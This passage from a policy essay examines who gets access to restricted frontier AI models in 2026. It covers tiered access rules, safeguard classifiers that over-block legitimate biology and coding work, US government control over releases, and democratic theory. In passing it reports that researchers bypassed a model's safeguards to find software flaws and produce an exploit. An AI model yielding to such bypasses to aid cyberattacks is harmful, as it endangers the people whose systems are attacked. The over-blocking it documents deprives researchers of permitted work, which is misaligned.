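| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Breaking into systems with permission in order to test them, and writing exploits | Two weeks, but currently longer |
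| Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Similar tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank payments | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

An individual applicant for Defense Access needs a government-issued photo ID and a description of their security work. A company's in-house team that wants Red Team Access needs evidence of an established security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It must also supply professional certificates, public work or a test report, and confirm that it runs background checks. Small testing firms can use a different route if they are at least a year old and have two certified testers.

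OpenAI uses a similar approach for biology. Applicants for trusted access must prove their identity and affiliation with an organisation, and their research must fit that organisation's mission. OpenAI says this helps it tell "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no legitimate scientific need. For its special access programme for life-science research, OpenAI also considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls. Approved users get more detailed answers on topics with both helpful and harmful uses, but the models still refuse to help with weapons. Organisations request an application from their OpenAI account representative, so applying is harder for a laboratory that has never had one than for a large customer.

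### Who waited longest

Foreign organisations have had the least reliable access. After the June order, the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept using the preview model, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, though it said it was working with the government to admit foreign partners. The rules published in October concern an applicant's identity, work and security, not nationality.

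Banks and hospitals also had uneven access. JPMorganChase had the model from the beginning, while in June other financial institutions and governments were still reviewing the risks it posed to them, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. Anthropic added healthcare, among other industries, that month because the first group had not represented it well.

Choosing organisations by how many people an attack would affect is a reasonable way to start, because it directs limited help to where it could save the most lives. But the rule works against small countries, however essential their services are to the people who live there. Ireland has about 5 million people, so an attack that shut every hospital in the country would directly affect far fewer than 100 million. Anthropic did not make 100 million a strict requirement, but a selection process that gives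 the number much weight will keep ranking Irish organisations low.

The application programme is also easier for large organisations to join. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project can apply for Defense Access, but must have a paid plan. From 15 December 2026, applicants for this tier must also use login methods that resist phishing and stop using long-lived access keys. These are sensible precautions against the theft of an approved user's access. A bank's security department has probably taken them already, but a small clinic may have nobody who knows how.

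### Harmless requests

Everyone else uses Fable, in which separate AI systems called classifiers screen for risky requests. When they detect one about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and less capable model answers instead. Anthropic made the classifiers broad so that it could release Fable 5 quickly in June. It reported that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they redirected most requests about biology and chemistry.

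A low average interruption rate can hide a heavy burden on a small group. Suppose biologists account for 3% of sessions, and the classifiers interrupt all of those sessions but only 1% of the rest. The overall rate would be about 4%, well below Anthropic's figure, even though biologists could hardly use the model for their work.

Customers complained about the safeguards, and Anthropic narrowed them. An August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In September the company reported that its security classifiers intervened about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Such large cuts suggest that Anthropic came to see many of the earlier interruptions as unnecessary.

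The August change mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a blood test meant, and did much less for professional scientists. That month Anthropic told researchers that Fable would continue to block "professional biology and drug development queries". At the time, the company was enrolling the first participants in an access programme for life scientists developed with the US government.

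On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards made little difference overall. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, flagged biology questions usually go to an older model, Opus 5, which scored 29% on the same test. The test also covers other sciences, so it does not measure exactly what a biologist loses. Still, a researcher whose questions are nearly all about drug design may pay for Fable and mostly get answers from a much weaker model.

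Safeguards hindered programmers somewhat more in the previous version, when Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a test of coding tasks and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also describes an important change for defenders, who could now use Fable to look for flaws in software, though not to write exploits. But Fable still passed requests to weaker models if users wanted to search a finished program for flaws without its source code (the human-readable text that programmers write), which is how hospitals buy much of their software.

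### Can a few defenders protect everyone?

The best argument for restricted access is that much of the world runs on the same software. When an engineer at a partner company repairs a flaw in the Linux operating system, the repair can protect a bank in Lagos that has no connection to Anthropic. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Giving everyone the model would have let criminals search the same programs at the same time, and an attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have missed. In April, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary to give the industry time to prepare.

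This argument works well for operating systems and browsers but less well for software that Anthropic's partners don't use. A regional hospital may depend on a booking system that a local company wrote fifteen years ago. The partners have little reason to examine it, but an attacker with a capable model could do so in an afternoon. Even when widely used software is repaired, the repair protects only people who install it. It can increase the danger for everyone else, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

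Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. That work often falls to open-source maintainers, many of them unpaid. A volunteer outside the programme, who has no access to the model, could therefore have to deal with a hundred reports from companies that have it.

Anthropic has partly answered this objection by offering the model's results without direct access to the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company explained that direct access creates the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. A security product can run Mythos in the background and give its customer only a warning or a suggested repair, so the customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its own scanning product for business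 customers in August and began working with other security companies to do the same.

This is probably the fairest solution for a small hospital, which needs working repairs more than an AI model. It also weakens the case for leaving outsiders unprotected, since a company can help them without giving them much that an attacker could use. The remaining constraints are mostly money and staff. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in April, and in August announced $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. The credits pay for computing, but volunteers still have to check the repairs in their own time.

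### Fair terms for applicants

Anthropic could not treat everyone identically without giving attackers the model. It could still treat people on equal terms, in Patten's sense, by basing access on danger and need and using the least burdensome checks that work. The October rules are much better than private invitations because applicants can see what they have to prove. The price has also fallen by about two-thirds since the preview. But members of the original partnership still have an advantage, because Anthropic is moving them straight into the highest tier.

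Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The published rules don't describe a way to appeal to anyone else. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It needs to be able to act quickly, since someone using a stolen account could do serious damage within hours. But a defender who loses access by mistake may be responding to an attack at the time, and could reasonably ask for a prompt review by someone who did not make the original decision.

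In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. So far the US government has been the main outside participant in choosing users. *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations without publicly explaining how it was selecting them. The government's involvement may reassure Americans, but a Spanish electricity company may have good reason not to describe its weakest systems to a foreign government.

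Alternatively, each country's cybersecurity agency could nominate hospitals, utilities and software maintainers for access, while the developer checks that they can keep the model secure. The agencies would know about local systems that Anthropic has never heard of. Some governments carry out cyberattacks, so the developer would need to be able to refuse a nominee, and an independent panel could review its reasons for refusing.

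### When a company makes the rule

Philosophers developed the principle of neutrality for states, which can coerce people. Anthropic cannot imprison anyone or collect taxes, and a dissatisfied customer can go to another company. Private organisations may usually act on their own ideals. A Catholic publisher, for example, may refuse to print atheist books, and few people would think this wrongs atheists.

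Companies can still acquire stronger duties when people depend on them. Under English common law, an innkeeper with a free room generally had to accept any traveller who could pay, partly because a person turned away at night might have nowhere else to go. The situation is similar when only a few companies have the best tools for repairing software. Competition offers limited protection if they all set similar conditions. An independent biologist without an institution does not qualify for OpenAI's trusted access, and would gain little from being free to switch companies if Anthropic turned her away too.

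Most of the unevenness here is between groups, since people lose out because of their country, employer or income. Identity checks can also burden people who hold a particular conception of the good. Some programmers work under pseudonyms because they believe people should be able to write and share software without revealing who they are. To get Defense Access as an individual, such a programmer would have to show Anthropic a photo ID and perhaps take a live selfie. Most participants must also let Anthropic keep records of their use for safety monitoring. Accepting these terms would require the programmer to compromise on something she may care about deeply, while a bank employee would give up little.

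Anthropic has a good reason to check identities, because otherwise a criminal could claim to be a defender. But it does not have to see the maintainer's passport itself. A software foundation that already knew her identity could vouch for her and accept responsibility if she misused the model. This would be less private than anonymity but less burdensome than the present rule.

A company's reasons may also be mixed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first partners, and all three sell access to Anthropic's models. But their software is so widely used that any sensible selection would have included them, and Google is also a competitor, so favouritism doesn't convincingly explain the choice. The classifiers that stop people from copying Fable's abilities are harder to judge, because they may prevent the spread of dangerous models without safeguards but also protect Anthropic's business.

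In its April announcement, Anthropic gave another reason for working with officials: the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". As with the chip export rules, people in other countries cannot be expected to share that reason. A private company is free to prefer its own country, but when the government helps choose who gets the tools, people can fairly expect the choice to meet the standards of neutrality that apply to governments.

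## Government control over model releases: effects on democratic institutions

In the summer of 2026 the US government helped Anthropic choose its users, set up a secret process for examining powerful models before release, made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days, and got OpenAI to delay the full launch of another model. Congress passed no new law for any of this. A few officials decided how dangerous a model was and what to do about it, without the debate and vote that the imaginary parliament held before banning large AI models. Most of the people affected had no way to challenge those decisions.

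### An order, a letter and a request

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom they may choose together with officials.

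The order's stated reason was national security, along with "our global AI dominance". It does not mention extinction or loss of control, so, like the chip quotas of 2025, it is only partly a survival-first policy. Participation is voluntary. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter forbidding all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, to use the models in any country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

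The two sides gave different accounts of what had happened. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, by then the former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said weaker models could find them too. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists eight other models that could do the same.

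If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable did little to stop criminals from using the technique, since they could have turned to one of the other models. The company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but Commerce's letter contained no evidence against it. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless programming requests more often, so ordinary users still faced some disruption after the controls ended.

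OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it first offered the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. The administration approved a general launch on 8 July. Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's best models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

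Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, strengthened that argument in July. He told a House committee that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). After that, a company could hardly treat a government request as optional.

### Who could object?

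The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular buyers, but had never used one to impose a ban this broad. The department does not have to invite public comment before sending one. Kessler said the letter also did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

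It is also doubtful that the export rules covered the models. They restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model. Commerce based the letter partly on a regulation about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, yet applied the ban to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein found the legal authority more plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself count as controlled technology. But that is a much stronger argument for blocking dangerous answers than for blocking every answer.

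No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer, asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026) but dropped the case once access returned. The case would have been hard to win anyway, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the statute people normally use to challenge government agencies. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

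| Step | Reason given | Who could challenge it | Who gained discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | National security and American leadership in AI | Congress, by passing a law | The NSA's director, who decides which models to cover |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | National security, without details | Anthropic, by negotiating or suing; a customer, in a lawsuit it later dropped | The Commerce Department |
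| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI cited the government's request | OpenAI, by refusing | The officials who approved the wider launch |
| Release framework, finished by 1 August | Unpublished | Anyone willing to sue for the documents | The officials who help select trusted partners |

The churches that challenged pandemic limits on worship were in a much stronger position because they could read the governor's rules, compare them with the rules for shops, and ask a judge to block the limits while the pandemic was still going on.

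### A framework almost nobody can read

Officials finished the framework on time, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By September, a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies that had read the rules were large, and that few open-source developers got a preview.

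Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It later narrowed its request to the framework's text, the list of trusted partners, the terms for companies that join a government clearinghouse for software flaws, and the legal authority for the arrangement. The government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and on 30 October refused to release any of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Officials withheld the seven-page framework under exemptions that cover, among other things, classified information and confidential internal advice.

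Some of this secrecy makes sense. A developer who knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the methods of assessment stayed secret. Officials could similarly publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, how long a review may last, and how they choose partners. They could also name the law that authorises the framework without helping anyone carry out a cyberattack.

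Voters have also lost a source of independent evidence. In June the administration reportedly told the Commerce body that tests advanced models to stop publishing reports on what those models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Someone who suspects officials of exaggerating or ignoring a danger now has little evidence beyond what the officials and the companies say.

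### Would people behind the veil insist on democracy?

One could defend all this by saying that catastrophic risk is too technical and too important to leave to voters. A careful philosophical argument begins with a similar thought, though it leads somewhere quite different. Rawls believed that people choosing principles behind the veil of ignorance would insist on equal political liberty, including one vote each. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that they have a reason not to:

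1. People behind the veil do not know which generation they belong to. They must therefore choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed.
2. They want to be able to exercise a sense of justice and live by a conception of the good. An existential catastrophe, as Porter and Gibbons define it, would permanently destroy humanity's ability to do either. People behind the veil would care greatly about preventing one, even if they thought only of their own generation, since Toby Ord puts the total risk over the next century at about one in six.
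3. They know some general facts about politics. Most voters learn little about complicated subjects, because learning takes time and one vote hardly ever changes a result. Many keep beliefs that their friends would punish them for giving up. Politicians who want to win the next election prefer benefits that voters can see to protection from distant dangers.
4. It is therefore doubtful that democracy always reduces existential risk as much as possible. Some system that nobody has tried might do better.
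5. So people behind the veil have some reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. They could let societies experiment, for example by giving better-informed citizens more power or by choosing legislators by lot.

Porter and Gibbons compare the choice to betting on several kinds of horse race while knowing almost nothing about the horses, except that one has three legs in casts. The others may be in a worse state, but it would still be odd to promise in advance to back that horse in every race.

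The conclusion is much narrower than it may sound, because Porter and Gibbons do not claim to know which system is safest and accept that it could be democracy. They also say other considerations may outweigh the reason they have found. Their experiments would keep every other liberty in Rawls's theory, including freedom of conscience, and any political inequality would have to benefit the people with less power too. These conditions rule out dictatorship. The argument also does little to support officials who keep their rules secret, because nobody can learn from an experiment without seeing how it is going.

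The argument applies less directly to AI than to some other dangers because people behind the veil may rely only on well-established, uncontroversial facts. Porter and Gibbons treat nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well-established risks, but they give AI with the wrong values as an example of a disputed one.

### Are voters the problem?

Defenders of democracy often reply to step 3 that a crowd can be wiser than its members. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about when this is true. If 1,001 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 55% chance of getting it right, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. Porter and Gibbons think that voters are probably below 50% on many important issues, including existential risk, and that they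 copy their opinions from parties and media that are often unreliable.

They are right that the theorem cannot guarantee good decisions, since real voters influence each other and often have no relevant option on the ballot. But the evidence on AI does not suggest the public is the main obstacle to caution. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted proof of control before companies built AI smarter than humans, and the companies have gone ahead anyway. If the danger from AI is serious, giving ordinary voters less power over AI could easily increase that danger.

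Existing democracies also do better than existing dictatorships in many ways, such as being richer and less prone to famine. Porter and Gibbons answer that liberal institutions such as free speech and the rule of law may explain this better than elections do, and that the comparison leaves out liberal systems without equal votes, which hardly anyone has tried. Comparing democracy with those systems is rather unfair, because it has two centuries of recorded failures and they have almost no record at all. Giving extra votes to the well informed might work well in theory, but somebody would have to write the test of political knowledge, and the party in power would want to influence it.

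Step 4 is also very easy to satisfy. Probably no political system *always* minimises existential risk, so doubting that democracy does cannot by itself count against democracy in particular. The same reasoning would give people behind the veil some reason not to require free speech, since a scientist who publishes the recipe for a virus might kill millions. Porter and Gibbons acknowledge in their conclusion that other parts of Rawls's theory may need revising for similar reasons, which many readers will count against the argument.

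Another reply is to reform democracy instead of giving it up. Political theorists have proposed constitutional protection for future generations, an ombudsman to enforce it, quotas for young legislators, extra weight for young people's votes, and chambers of citizens chosen by lot. Porter and Gibbons object that concern for the future is not enough if voters remain badly informed, and that quotas and weighted votes already depart from political equality. They prefer the chambers, because members would have time to listen to experts, but suspect a chamber that screened out the most ignorant citizens might do even better.

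Putting survival first might support giving experts more voting power, but democracies already use expertise without changing anyone's vote. Central bankers set interest rates and inspectors ground unsafe aircraft, under laws that elected legislators can change. An AI inspectorate could work the same way. If it performs about as well as the best realistic alternative, people choosing behind a veil of ignorance have little to gain by giving up equal votes.

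Rawls had a further reason for wanting political equality, which Porter and Gibbons mostly set aside. He thought people need a secure sense of their own worth, and that in a just society they get it from equal citizenship rather than from their income. If the law gives a graduate two votes and a cleaner one, it publicly treats the cleaner's judgment as worth half as much. Porter and Gibbons reply that judges already have powers that other people lack, and that nobody takes this as an insult. But a judge's extra powers belong to her office, and her vote counts the same as the cleaner's.

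### Bostrom's urn

Porter and Gibbons consider who should have political power, while Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks how much power governments might need. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

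Bostrom thinks we may have been lucky that nuclear weapons require materials that are very hard to produce. If anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass, most people would never do it. But among billions of people a few would, and cities might become impossible to live in.

According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes first. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. The world is exposed because police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from causing harm, no authority can reliably stop states from harming each other, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use almost any weapon.

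Changing everyone's motives is hardly practical, which leaves preventive policing and global governance. Police would need to be able to stop nearly every attempt before it succeeded, and a global body would need to be able to make states cooperate. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI examines the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He does not recommend building this now, but he argues that if the hypothesis is true, we have a reason to develop such capacities, though other reasons may count against doing so.

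The biggest of those other reasons is that whoever controlled the system might never have to give it up. Bostrom himself recognises this danger. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan explained why it could be greater than under earlier tyrannies. Totalitarian governments have tended to weaken when an old leader died, and when people could see that life was better abroad. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to compare with, and good surveillance would make doubters much easier to find before they could become leaders.

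Porter and Gibbons also count permanent, universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survives it. A policy that makes extinction less likely can therefore make existential catastrophe more likely overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a black-ball technology killing everyone this century, and that universal surveillance would halve it. If the surveillance also brought a 6% chance of permanent tyranny if humanity survived, the total risk would be 5% plus 6% of the remaining 95%, or 10.7%, slightly higher than without surveillance. Surveillance would reduce the total risk only if the added chance of tyranny were below about 5.3%, and nobody knows how to estimate that chance so precisely. Cremer and Kemp similarly list the dangers of exceptional measures among the problems that extinction researchers have neglected.

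Controlling a few AI companies is far less intrusive than monitoring everyone in the world. If the most dangerous models stay on those companies' servers, governments may never need to monitor what people do at home. This is one of the best arguments for acting early, and it applies to model releases as well as chips. But this approach leaves a powerful technology under the control of a few, so the rules for the few who control it matter a great deal.

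### Power over the next decision

Most of the losses discussed so far stay roughly the same size after the policy starts. For example, a company might spend $2 million a year on safety paperwork. If legislators later decide that this was unfair, they can refund the money or change the threshold, as long as they are still free to do so. A loss of political power is different because it changes who takes part in that decision.

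The NSA's director decides which models count as dangerous today. If the director keeps the evidence secret, outsiders cannot show that the danger has passed or that officials looked for it in the wrong place. The engineer whose main purpose in life is to build new minds could once have argued her case before the parliament. Now she would have to persuade an official who doesn't have to hear her or explain the decision, and who might have to admit a mistake to agree with her. People with an interest in the present arrangement decide every later question about fairness, including whether to compensate her.

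Government control over releases also threatens neutrality between conceptions of the good, even if the original reason for it was neutral. Officials could widen their definition of danger. They might begin with models that can attack a power grid and later treat a model as dangerous because it spreads a religious or political outlook they dislike. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly require changes to what a model says before allowing its release. It also imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the other. There is no evidence that officials have done either, but a secret framework would make it hard for anyone to find out.

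Critics on the right reach a similar conclusion. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that even a regulatory choke point built with good intentions "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for later administrations. "Inevitably" is too strong, since many agencies license drugs and aircraft without becoming political tools, but those agencies work under published standards and companies can take them to court.

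If the government gave up control over model releases, a few chief executives whom voters can't remove would decide which risks everybody takes. Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models through a lawful and transparent process. It is therefore reasonable to compare officials with strong checks, officials with weak ones, and companies with hardly any. The June letter moved a decision from companies to officials, but did little to make them accountable for it.

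### Keeping the power in check

Published reasons would have made the most immediate difference in June. If Commerce had described the technique that worried it, independent researchers could have checked within days whether other models were equally capable. When the full evidence has to stay secret, officials could publish a short summary and show the rest to judges and a congressional committee. De Mooy also wants the government to report every year how many models it has reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Published reasons do not stop a determined official from making a bad decision, but they give opponents grounds to challenge it.

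A court can actually reverse the decision. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court quickly and prove that the ban was justified. Judges have not settled whether AI models deserve the same protection as films, but Congress could adopt a similar procedure without waiting for them. The procedure would have to be fast. Legion sued 11 days after the letter, and the ban ended seven days later, before any judge had ruled. Users should be able to sue as well as developers, because a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer to negotiate.

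Court review also has limits, because judges know little about AI and tend to defer to officials who cite national security. If Commerce had been right about Fable, a judge who lifted the ban too soon could have let criminals attack a hospital.

De Mooy proposes a maximum length for the review of a single model, after which the developer may release it unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. This would be sensible for most models. But if a model might kill millions of people, releasing it automatically because an examiner was late would be reckless, so officials should be able to get a short extension from a judge, though they would still have to request it.

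The scheme as a whole also needs an expiry date, but an expiry date does little if the person who holds the power can extend it alone. Under American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years.

The Center for American Progress suggests letting Congress override restrictions on a model. Since 1983, however, the Supreme Court has required any such override to go to the president, who can veto it. Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to overturn the veto, so a president with the support of just over a third of one house could keep the restriction. If the power to restrict models lapsed unless Congress voted to renew it, the president would need a majority in both houses to keep it. Members could use each renewal to demand the framework's text,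 hear from the people it had harmed, and change the definition of a covered model.

A renewal vote carries the opposite risk, that a deadlocked Congress lets a necessary power lapse. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting the first deadline two or three years away and requiring a vote well before then. They might also let existing restrictions on specific models continue for a few months after the deadline, so that developers could not release a dangerous model just because the vote was late.
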